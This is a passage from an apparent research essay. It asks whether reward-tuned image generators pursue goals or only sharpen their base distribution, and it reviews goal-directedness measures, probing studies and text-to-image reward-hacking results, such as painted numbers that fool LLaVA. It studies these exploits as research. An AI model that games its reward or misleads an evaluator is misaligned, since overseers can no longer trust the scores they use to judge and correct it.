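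Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that measures of this type, including MEG, mix up goal-directedness with ability. Their score divides a model's improvement over random action by the improvement it would make if it used its abilities fully. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower after measuring the blocks with a noisy tool. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block, then simulated how tall its towers should have been. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements.

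An image generator might similarly be able to draw cartoons on request but rarely draw them otherwise. If we count drawing only cartoons as full use of this ability and again use the base generator as the baseline, the tilt at β = 1 scores (0.63 − 0.12)/(3 − 0.12) = 0.18 and the tilt at β = 0.5 scores 0.75. This score usefully separates what a generator can draw from what it usually draws, but it still depends only on average reward.

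### When the goal is unknown

MEG's version for unknown goals tries many utility functions and keeps the one that predicts best. If the base generator is the baseline and any function of the image is allowed, this version explains any tuned generator completely, because some reward always makes the frequencies of its images optimal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, in their original setting, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. The same problem arises when scoring an image generator on its images, because those are its actions.

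Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, fitted such a reward to the difference between Stable Diffusion and a version designed to be safer. They trained a separate network so that its gradient matched the difference between the two generators' outputs during denoising. The fitted function gave lower scores to violent and hateful images, so it helps summarize how the generators differ. But Nuti et al. also prove that, under mild conditions, such a function always exists for two diffusion models without approximation error and is unique up to a constant, so finding one is not evidence that the second generator has it as a goal.

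### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behavior. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent is something that optimizes a function. Each explanation is a weighted average over many candidates, and the two start with equal odds. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

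They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to the cell in front of the triangle and its last move. The candidate agents took the shortest path to one of the balloons, with some rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles, the negative log likelihood was 18.0 for the device explanation and 37.5 for the agent explanation, which strongly favors a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 18.2 and 11.3, which favors an agent by nearly a thousand to one.

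Another path led toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The agent model scored 30.3 on this path if it allowed the goal to change and 92.1 if it didn't. The device model scored 64.5, and lower scores are better, so whether the path was classified as an agent's or a device's depended on whether the experimenters allowed agents to change goals.

For a tuned image generator, the choice of device model matters at least as much. Suppose a sharpened sampler with β = 0.5 produces the images in the running example. Let the agent model favor high-reward images while starting from the base generator's habits, which makes it the tilted distribution again. The average evidence per image is then:

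| Device model | Evidence for an agent, in nats per image |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for each kind of image | 0.32 |
| Base generator | 2.84 |
| Base generator tilted by the reward | 0 |

If the base generator is the device model, ten images typically favor an agent by about two trillion to one, even though a sharpened sampler made them. If the tilted base generator is the device model, the two explanations give every image the same probability, so no number of images will change the odds. The tilted base generator is the right choice here because the alternative to a goal-directed generator is a sharpened sampler. Using the base generator alone only tests whether tuning changed anything.

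A different agent model would break the tie, but not usefully. In Orseau and colleagues' model, the agent chooses the best option with some fixed probability and spreads its errors evenly over the others. At β = 1, this model fits the tilt worse than the tilted device model by 0.15 nats per image, so 100 images would favor the device model by millions to one. At β = 0.5, the difference is only 0.003 nats per image. This comparison tests whether errors are spread evenly between photos and paintings, which has little to do with whether the generator has a goal.

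Orseau and colleagues also consider favoring shorter descriptions. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network is a purely reactive mapping from board positions to moves, but a list of its weights is enormously long, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. A list of a tuned image generator's weights would be equally long, but the generator can also be described briefly as "the base generator, tilted by this reward with this β". That description has the same ingredients as "something that wants this reward and starts from the base generator", so comparing their lengths would hardly help choose between them.

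### Do the scores measure a property of the generator?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that any such score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system, not an objective property. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all of these equally well. Another is that the result can depend on how the tester sets up the problem. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit, and whether the mouse counts as affecting the outcome depends on the formalization.

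Portraits with evening light raise the same difficulty. If evening light, warm colors and high reward always went together during tuning, all three may predict the tuned generator's portraits equally well. The figures in the running example also support Rajcic and Søgaard. The tilt at β = 0.5 scores 0.28 or 2.84 depending on the baseline, and its images can leave the odds of an agent unchanged or raise them to trillions to one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that anyone who attributes agency relies on arbitrary commitments, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings.

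An instrumentalist would reply that attributing a goal is justified as long as it helps predict behavior, so the scores were never meant to detect a hidden property. MacDermott and colleagues adopt this view from Dennett. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because it measures goal-directedness relative to stated candidate objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the scores as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings, so they disagree with instrumentalists less than their paper's title suggests.

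The reply is a fair defense of the scores, but it doesn't help distinguish a goal-directed generator from a sharpened sampler. Knowing the reward improves predictions of the sharpened sampler's images by 2.84 nats per image. If a system has a goal whenever attributing one improves predictions, then both the sampler and the best-of-ten procedure have goals. Calling a generator goal-directed in the stronger sense also implies that it would draw something else if that served the outcome better. An instrumentalist can account for this by asking which description predicts better when conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

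### Changed environments and internal probes

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to stop the water in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. They criticize the approach of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does, which could lead it to classify the rock as an agent.

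By this definition, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. The same applies to a tuned generator, because retraining it with a different reward would change its images, but replacing the reward model without retraining would not. Experimenters can use frozen weights to test the weaker requirement that behavior learned in training should still serve the goal in new situations.

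Xu and Rivera looked for signs of goal-directedness inside networks. They reasoned that a policy trained on sparse rewards, which arrive in only a few situations, has to look further ahead than one that gets constant feedback. As a rough analogue, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using a training signal from either one random token per text or every token. They then trained a classifier to tell the resulting models apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs. On models tuned with a different set of problems, the classifier still ranked the one-token versions as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token and then the every-token versions. Its accuracy was above 70% for the densely trained models.

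The link from sparse training to goals is weak, however. In a separate experiment with a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as before, which Xu and Rivera count as evidence against the method. A similar classifier for image generators might also detect only that a generator had been reward-tuned, which nobody disputes, because many tuning methods give sparse feedback in the form of one score per finished image.

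*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B by changing its environment and by using probes, which are small networks trained to read information from a larger network's activations. The model had to reach a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it. The goal square predicts most of this behavior, but not the moves toward the useless key, which the researchers suspect come from associations learned in training.

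Their best probe identified the contents of about 70% of cells. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map recovered by the probe, as were about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Many moves that seemed not to pursue the goal may therefore have happened because the model had the map wrong. Another probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the move, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

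These results show that the network contains information about the grid and upcoming moves, but not that the model uses it to choose moves. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

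An image generator lacks most of what made this study possible. In a grid, the experimenters could move the goal and calculate the best route to it, so they knew in advance what a goal-directed agent should do. A new prompt changes what the generator should draw, but it usually doesn't determine which image would best serve a suspected goal. The generator also has no obvious counterpart to the map. The nearest candidate is an estimate of the finished image's reward, which a probe might read from the activations at an early denoising step. But a sharpened sampler's best steps also depend on expected reward, so finding such an estimate would be likely under either description. An experimenter would have to change the estimate inside the network and see whether the later steps change. That kind of intervention had little effect on the language model.

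## The same look across unrelated prompts

After reward tuning, a generator often has a recognizable style. It may render bears, toasters and coffee cups as similar-looking paintings, even when no prompt asks for a painting. An observer might take this as a sign that the tuned generator has a preference, since the same habit in a person would suggest a taste for painting. A tester can easily check for a recurring style by giving the base and tuned generators many unrelated prompts and looking for features that are common in the tuned images and rare in the base images. Researchers have found plenty of such features, but a sharpened sampler should produce them too.

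### Artwork and cartoons

Black and colleagues saw two recurring styles while testing DDPO. In one experiment, they tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the names of 45 common animals, with a predicted aesthetic rating as the reward, and the model's outputs changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. It doesn't take the prompt into account, so it tends to score artwork higher for any animal. A tilt computed separately for each of the 45 prompts would therefore lead to artwork every time.

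The second style is harder to explain because nobody had rewarded it directly. It appeared in the experiment with the cycling dolphin, where the reward depended on descriptions of the images by the vision-language model LLaVA. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic during tuning. Black and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Pictures of animals doing everyday human activities may be more often cartoons than photographs in the base generator's training data, or LLaVA may recognize simple, cartoon-like images more easily, which would give them higher scores.

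The first explanation can account for a large drift even if the reward doesn't depend on style. Suppose that, when prompted for a bear riding a bike, the base generator makes a cartoon 20% of the time and a photo 80% of the time, and that the bear is riding the bike in 30% of the cartoons but only 5% of the photos. Correct images then make up 10% of the total, and 60% of those are cartoons. A reward for correctness alone could raise the share of cartoons from 20% to 60%.

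It couldn't raise the share any further, though, so a tester could have people pick out the base generator's correct images and count the cartoons among them. If nearly all are cartoons, the first explanation is enough. If only 60% are, something else must have contributed, such as higher scores for cartoons or training that overshot its target. Comparing the scores of correct cartoons and correct photos would test the second explanation directly. Both explanations are compatible with a sharpened sampler and with a goal-directed generator, which would draw cartoons if they produced a better match.

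The styles also spread beyond the training prompts. Black and colleagues tested the generator tuned for aesthetic ratings on 38 new animals and 50 everyday objects, including toasters and chairs. Its ratings rose on both, though less on the objects. The generator tuned to match prompts also improved on new animals and activities, such as a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam. Black and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with current understanding, since one might expect tuning to affect only the training prompts.

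### One set of weights for every prompt

Spread of this kind is less surprising because the generator uses the same weights for every prompt, as the dolphin result already suggested. The effect of one update on another prompt follows from a short calculation. An update that reinforces image x for prompt c moves the weights a small distance in the direction ∇ log p(x | c). To a first approximation, the log-probability of a different image y for a different prompt d then changes by

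step size × (score of x − average score) × [∇ log p(x | c) · ∇ log p(y | d)].

The bracket is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one per image, which record how strongly each weight affects that image. The product is large and positive if the two images depend on the same weights in the same way. If painted bears and painted toasters both depend on weights that control brushwork, rewarding painted bears makes painted toasters more likely, even if no toaster appears in training.

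For example, suppose the base generator renders 20% of its bears and 10% of its toasters as paintings, and tuning on bears raises the figure for bears to 90%. The odds of a painted bear rise from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. If all of this change carries over to toasters, the odds of a painted toaster rise by the same factor, from 1:9 to 4:1, so 80% of toasters are paintings. If only half of the change in log odds carries over, the odds rise by a factor of 6, and 40% of toasters are paintings. This second case would resemble the weaker effect on everyday objects.

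The same sharing extends across denoising steps. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 by following the gradient of the reward itself, which is possible when the reward model is a neural network. The version that needed the least compute calculated this gradient through only the last of 50 denoising steps. The resulting weight changes still affected the whole process, and had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to alter the images substantially. Clark and colleagues also found that a style learned from 45 animal prompts appeared on quite different subjects.

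Consistency across prompts is therefore likely whether or not the generator has a preference. Its probability is near 1 in both cases, so observing it barely changes the odds that a preference exists.

### Where the particular look comes from

The reward mostly seems to determine which look spreads, though shared weights may explain why it spreads. Clark and colleagues tuned generators on the same 45 animals with three different rewards and got clearly different styles. The human-preference score HPSv2, for instance, led to more colorful and less photorealistic pictures.

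In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens rather than by denoising, for about 3,000 steps under each reward. HPS predicts human preferences, GDino uses an object detector to look for the things named in the prompt, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether image and prompt match. The fourth reward combined HPS and GDino.

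| Reward | Typical look | Effect on other scores |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color | Object accuracy and prompt match fell |
| GDino | Plain scenes centered on the objects | Preference, aesthetic and quality scores fell |
| ORM | Plain scenes centered on the objects | Preference, aesthetic and quality scores fell |
| HPS and GDino | Still saturated and unrealistic | Gains were moderate and steadier |

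Each reward mainly improved the scores closest to it. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. PickScore, another measure of human preference, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. A generator that had acquired a general goal of making good pictures should have done better on independent measures of quality, so these results are evidence against that goal. They don't rule out a narrower goal, such as getting a high HPS score.

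Under all four rewards, the images often had distorted structure, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a distorted one for the same prompt. They counted a tie as half a success, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image scored higher | Distorted image scored higher | Tie |
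|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| GDino | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

HPS's results were consistent with random guessing, and Aesthetic Score did somewhat worse. ImageReward was clearly better than chance but still wrong in nearly a third of the pairs. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, which makes sense because they check whether a racket is present, not whether its frame is bent.

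Hong and colleagues describe the distortions as a loophole that the generator exploits, which may be too strong. A flaw that doesn't affect the reward keeps its original frequency under a tilt, so the distortions could persist simply because nothing removed them. Their realism ratings on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o is the judge, also don't show that tuning generally made images less realistic. For the smaller Janus-Pro, realism rose from 0.36 before tuning to between 0.41 and 0.48, depending on the reward. For the larger one, it fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with HPS and 0.52 with GDino, but rose to 0.58 with ORM. Realism covers more than distortion, so a direct count of distorted images before and after tuning would be better evidence.

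Changing the reward also changed the look. Hong and colleagues built an additional reward from a vision-language model, using automatically optimized instructions for detecting distortions. This reward chose correctly in 80% of the pairs. When they added it to HPS when training the smaller Janus-Pro, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and the colors became more balanced.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with the flow model FLUX in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned it on HPS-v2.1 and measured how much of the range of real painting styles its images covered when prompts named particular styles. Coverage dropped from 0.179 to 0.130 with DanceGRPO and to 0.044 with Flow-GRPO. They then learned a correction for the reward's bias toward glossy images, and a generator tuned on the corrected reward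 reached 0.253. Rewards can also be biased toward certain subject matter. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) identifies good-looking faces as one source of inflated scores, so if a tuned generator keeps drawing such faces, the reward model is the first place to look.

### Scaling and adding styles

Clark and colleagues also found that they could turn a learned style up or down by arithmetic. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A layer that originally computes Wx then computes

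Wx + a × BAx,

where B and A are the small trained matrices and the multiplier a is 1 during training. Lowering a after training moved the images smoothly back toward those of the base generator. Clark and colleagues found this more effective against overfitting to the reward than early stopping or a KL penalty.

They then added together the weight changes from two separate runs, one tuned for PickScore and one for HPSv2, with different multipliers. Without further training, this produced images that combined the two styles and were more detailed and more saturated than the base generator's.

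The reward-tilted distribution behaves in a comparable way. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ have strengths a and b, then

log(p*(x)/p0(x)) = a r₁(x) + b r₂(x) + constant.

Changing a strength rescales that reward's contribution, and a second reward's contribution is added to the first. The parallel is only loose, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, and Clark and colleagues show example images rather than measured probabilities. Still, their results suggest that much of what tuning adds is an adjustable shift in style. This is easy to explain if the model is a sharpened sampler, but it is only weak evidence against a goal, since a weight change that encoded a goal might also fade smoothly when scaled down.

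### Two missing controls

Before attributing a look to the reward, let alone to a preference, a tester needs to know what the generator would drift toward without that reward. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, show how strong this drift can be with fixed weights and no reward. They had Stable Diffusion XL draw an image, LLaVA describe it in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL draw the description, for 100 rounds. They ran this loop from 100 deliberately varied prompts, each at seven settings of the randomness in LLaVA's descriptions, for 700 runs in all.

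The runs ended in a few stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". The number of groups depends on the clustering method, but the repetition is easy to see in their images. Someone who saw only the final images might conclude that the system preferred lighthouses.

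The image generator may not be the main cause, however. When Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four describing models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%. The loop also feeds each result back in, which doesn't happen when a generator makes a single image. The study is therefore a reason to be careful about inferring preferences from repetition, but it doesn't show what an untuned generator's defaults are. To find those, a tester should generate many images from the base generator with prompts that leave the style open, and count the styles. LLaVA, which described images in this loop, also supplied the descriptions for the reward under which DDPO's images became cartoons.

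The other control is to tune on random rewards, which Black and colleagues did not report doing. One version gives each image a fresh random number as its score. The score is then unrelated to the image, so the updates cancel on average, and a drift that recurs in several runs must come from the training procedure. The other version scores images using a network with fixed random weights. That reward is meaningless but consistent, so training can raise it. If each such network produced its own look, and that look spread to new prompts as readily as the artwork did, this would show that the spread doesn't require a sensible reward or a preference for what the reward measures.

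### Prompts on which the usual look lowers the reward

A stronger test would use prompts on which the habitual look earns a lower reward. Suppose a generator tuned to match prompts now draws most animals as cartoons. The tester would find new prompts for which the reward model used in training scores cartoons lower than photos, then see what the generator draws.

If a prompt asks outright for a black-and-white photograph, even the base generator will mostly produce one, and the tuned generator may do so only because it still follows instructions. The best prompts are ones where the base generator draws cartoons about as often as usual but the reward is now higher for photos. The tester can find them by using the reward to score the base generator's cartoons and photos for many candidate prompts, and should set the required difference in scores before looking at any of the tuned generator's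 images.

Suppose a base generator draws cartoons 20% of the time on both ordinary and conflict prompts. Cartoons receive 3β more reward than other images on ordinary prompts and 3β less on conflict prompts.

| | Cartoons on ordinary prompts | Cartoons on conflict prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 20% | 20% |
| Tilt computed separately for each prompt | 83% | 1% |
| Same shift in style on every prompt | 83% | 83% |
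| Generator that pursues the reward | Most images | Few images |

The tilt switches looks because its formula includes the reward for the current prompt. On an ordinary prompt, it multiplies the odds of a cartoon by e³, or about 20, and on a conflict prompt it divides them by the same number. The calculation doesn't take into account what the generator usually draws. A switch to photos would look like a flexible choice of means, but simple reweighting also predicts it.

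A real network, however, has to generalize from ordinary prompts to conflict prompts it never saw in training, and shared weights may carry the cartoon style over. The test can therefore do more to refute pursuit of the reward than to support it. As an illustration, suppose a generator that pursues the reward would switch with probability 0.9, and a real network that only approximates the tilt would switch with probability 0.5. If the odds of pursuit start at 1 to 9, a switch changes them to 1 to 5, while a failure to switch changes them to 1 to 45. Persistent cartoons would still be compatible with a goal of drawing cartoons, which would need a separate test.

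Some existing results resemble this test. Clark and colleagues noticed that their tuned generator produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, generators tuned on HPS-v2.1 kept their usual look when prompts asked for "low key" or "black and white" pictures. The reward model may also score the usual look highly on such prompts, in which case these results don't show habit overriding reward. Chen and colleagues show an oily, heavily rendered image that HPS-v2.1 scored highly for a prompt about minimalism.

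The closest data come from *Position*, in which Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that tuning for a single standard of beauty overrides what users ask for. They rewrote 300 ordinary captions to request qualities people usually find unattractive, such as poor lighting or clashing colors, and generated an image from each version. They checked how often reward models gave the higher score to the image that better fitted the rewritten caption. PickScore did so in 85% of cases, HPSv2.1 in 57% and HPSv3 in 38%.

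The tuned generators differed in a similar way. A version of FLUX tuned on HPSv2.1 and a measure of prompt match failed to produce a better fit to the rewritten caption about 64% of the time, significantly more often than its base. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore had no significant drop in success (p = 0.57), though its images were still prettier than its base's. So the generator whose reward usually favored the requested ugliness still mostly produced it. This pattern would be expected whether tuning tilted the images separately for each prompt or the generator pursued the reward. But the comparison covers only two tuned generators, with different bases, and even a slight difference between the two images counted as success.

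A smaller experiment on faces points the other way. Guo and colleagues asked for happy, sad, angry and fearful faces and used an image-text matching model to score how well each emotion came across. The tuned FLUX scored higher than its base on happy faces (0.61 against 0.50), but lower on sad ones (0.36 against 0.48) and much lower on angry ones (0.27 against 0.51). Yet when the prompt described sadness, HPSv2 scored a sad face above a happy version of the same picture 88% of the time, and for anger the figure was 70%. So the generator seems to have kept making pleasant faces even where other expressions would usually have earned more reward, as it would if shared weights carried the style over. It isn't certain that the pleasant faces reduced its reward, because the faces HPSv2 scored came from another generator and the tuning used version 2.1 of that reward together with a second one.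 Scoring the tuned FLUX's own sad and cheerful faces with its exact training reward would settle this.

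## Exploits that carry over to new settings

When a generator produces pleasant faces that lower its reward, this looks like a habit. Using an exploit, an image feature that raises the reward score without improving the image in the intended sense, looks more like the pursuit of reward. If a tuned generator used exploits wherever they were available, an observer might reasonably conclude that it was trying to raise its score. Checking whether exploits carry over to new settings is therefore a promising test, but much depends on what is new about the setting.

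### Eight turtles labeled as six

Black and colleagues found the clearest example when they used DDPO to tune a generator on prompts that specified a number of animals. As with the cycling animals, the reward came from the vision-language model LLaVA. The generator began to paint text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. In one image, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. LLaVA took the text as the number of animals, so the image scored well. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which writing inside an image misleads a model about what the image shows.

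On their project page, Black and colleagues write that DDPO "was able to successfully fool LLaVA". Training could have produced this result even if the generator had no representation of a judge. Some of the base generator's training pictures presumably contained signs or titles, so it may have occasionally produced letter-like marks. Suppose the prompt asked for six turtles and most images in a batch showed the wrong number, but one had marks that LLaVA read as "six". The update would have made the steps behind that image more probable, so later batches would have contained more lettering. The more legible examples would have scored higher, and training would have reinforced those too.

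Rare successes have a large effect because DDPO rescales the scores for each prompt to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one image in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, the rescaled scores are 9.95 and −0.10, so the success counts about 99 times as much as any single failure. Successes on one prompt may also help on others because all prompts share the same weights, so an update that makes "six" more legible above turtles may do the same above wolves.

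This process gives the network no information about LLaVA, because the score only affects how the weights change. Drawing exactly six turtles would also have scored well, but training can only strengthen what the generator already does occasionally, and readable lettering may have been easier to improve. Black and colleagues don't report how often the base generator painted numbers, so nobody can check whether an existing tendency to paint them could explain the change. The bad spelling doesn't show whether the generator was pursuing a high score, because if LLaVA already accepted "sixx", neither training nor a generator with that goal would correct it.

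*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature-level exploitation, in which a model amplifies a surface trait that correlates with high scores, from evaluator-level exploitation, in which a model treats the evaluator as something it can manipulate. The turtles could belong in either category, because the image would look the same either way.

Unwanted lettering is still a problem in newer systems. Ban and colleagues observed that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text, and added a separate reward that checks each image for such text.

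### Four kinds of transfer

If a tuned generator has learned to draw numbers that mislead LLaVA, a tester can change the prompt, the reward model or the task.

| What changes | Sharpened sampler | Goal-directed generator |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt: teapots instead of turtles | Paints numbers | Paints numbers |
| The reward model: a new one also misreads painted numbers | Paints numbers, which score well | Paints numbers, which score well |
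| The reward model: a new one has a different weakness | Keeps painting numbers | Switches exploits, if it can tell that the reward model has changed and knows the new weakness |
| The task: painted numbers don't help, but another exploit would | Probably doesn't use the other exploit | Uses the other exploit, if it knows enough about the reward model |

Testing a generator on new prompts doesn't reveal whether it has a goal, for the same reason that a recurring style doesn't. LLaVA would presumably misread a number above teapots too, so a generator seeking reward would paint one there, but shared weights would carry the lettering over even without that goal. In the experiment with cycling animals, Black and colleagues found that better prompt matching spread much less to objects, such as an apple playing soccer, than to new animals. They don't say whether the painted numbers spread.

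Images that exploit one reward model may also score highly on another with the same weakness. This reflects a property of the two reward models rather than the generator, since the tester could run the whole experiment on saved images after deleting the generator.

A reward model with a different weakness could in principle separate the two descriptions. But replacing the reward model without retraining doesn't change the images, even if the generator pursues reward, because the generator can't discover the new weakness without feedback. Further training would supply feedback but also change the generator. The tester could name the new reward model in the prompt, but the generator would need to have already learned what the name implies.

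A new task is more promising because the generator does receive a different prompt. Suppose the prompts now ask for animals made of glass. On these prompts LLaVA ignores lettering, but it accepts an ordinary animal with bright white highlights as glass. An exact tilt would favor highlights, but a real network trained only on counting would be unlikely to produce more of them, because highlights don't look much like lettering. If they became much more frequent anyway, the network might have learned something more general about what LLaVA accepts.

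If the generator doesn't use the highlights, that is very weak evidence against a goal, since even a generator that pursued reward might not know about them. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator that pursues reward would use the highlights with probability 0.2, and one that only approximates the tilt would use them with probability 0.05. If the odds that the generator has a goal start at 1 to 9, seeing highlights raises them to 4 to 9, while not seeing them lowers the odds only to about 1 to 11.

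### A text-recognition reward

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how other scores change when a generator exploits a reward. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on prompts that asked for lettering. The reward was the lettering's accuracy, as measured by a text-recognition program. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts.

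| Score | Base generator | Tuned without a KL penalty | Tuned with GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition (the reward) | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 9.75 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 22.41 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 21.60 |

The damage clearly didn't raise scores from the other reward models. Both descriptions predict this for a generator with fixed weights. It is also uncertain how much of the damage was an exploit. A blurred background may make letters easier to recognize, or it may have appeared only because the reward didn't penalize it. A tester could find out by blurring the backgrounds of the base generator's images and scoring them again.

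GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, looks for images that the training reward rates suspiciously highly. For each image, it calculates

suspicion = share of the batch beaten on the training reward − average share beaten on two other scores.

An image that beats 95% of its batch on text recognition but only 30% on the other scores gets a suspicion score of 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of the batch. In this experiment, that kept nearly all the gain in lettering and prevented most of the damage. ImageReward was one of the two scores used to calculate suspicion, so its recovery is weaker evidence than that of HPSv3 or PickScore. The method would also miss an exploit that misled both of those scores as well as text recognition. GARDO is a poor choice for comparisons with a tilt because it has no fixed base: it periodically replaces the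 reference generator with a recent copy of the tuned one.

One of their smaller findings supports the account that exploits are a product of the training arithmetic. When all the images for a prompt score almost the same, dividing by the standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. Removing the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and ImageReward from 0.61 to 0.68, with text recognition at 0.92. The improvement is modest, but it came from changing how the scores entered the update, with the same base generator and reward.

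Useful abilities carry over as well. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base generator succeeded 1% of the time, ordinary tuning without a KL penalty raised this to 28%, and GARDO raised it to 38%. If correct counting can carry over to a number absent from training, ordinary generalization could also explain why painted numbers carry over.

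### Exploits as adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that exploits in image generation are much the same thing. In their account, a reward model is least reliable where a tiny change in the image causes a large change in the score. They measure this with

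sharpness = average of [reward of the image − lowest reward within a distance ρ of it].

One study approximates the lowest reward by moving the image a short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest. During tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations come from tracking the scores throughout training, so they could partly reflect unrelated trends over time.

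Their remedy provides better evidence. It trains the generator on approximately the lowest reward near each image and near the generator's current weights, so narrow peaks in the score no longer help. They applied it to AlignProp, which follows the gradient of the reward. On one set of prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the remedy, the scores reached 32.02 and 21.53. This doesn't rule out a goal, because a goal-directed generator would also use fewer exploits if fewer were available, but it shows that the local shape of the reward can account for much of the behavior.

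This account also explains how an exploit could transfer between reward models without any intent. Suppose an exploit moves an image a short distance ρ in the direction that raises one reward fastest. To a first approximation, a second reward r₂ changes by

ρ × length of ∇r₂ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients of the two rewards. If the gradients are equally long and cos θ is 0.3, the second reward rises by 30% as much as the first. The formula has no term for the generator or its aims. Hong and colleagues point out that many reward models are built on encoders such as CLIP or BLIP, so some overlap between their gradients would be unsurprising.

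Transfer is only an inference from Kim and Sim's results, because they didn't design exploits for one reward model and then test them on another. Transfer may be small, because in their experiments and those of He and colleagues, other scores often fell when the training reward rose. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) likewise reports that tuning on PickScore tends to reduce image quality, while tuning on text recognition slightly harms aesthetics.

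As a control, a tester could adjust the pixels of an ordinary image directly to raise one reward, without using a generator, and then score the result with several other reward models. This would show how much transfer to expect from a procedure that has no goal beyond the one the tester gave it and learns nothing from one image to the next. If its exploits transfer as often as the tuned generator's, transfer between reward models is no evidence that the generator has a goal.

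### Transfer between tasks in language models

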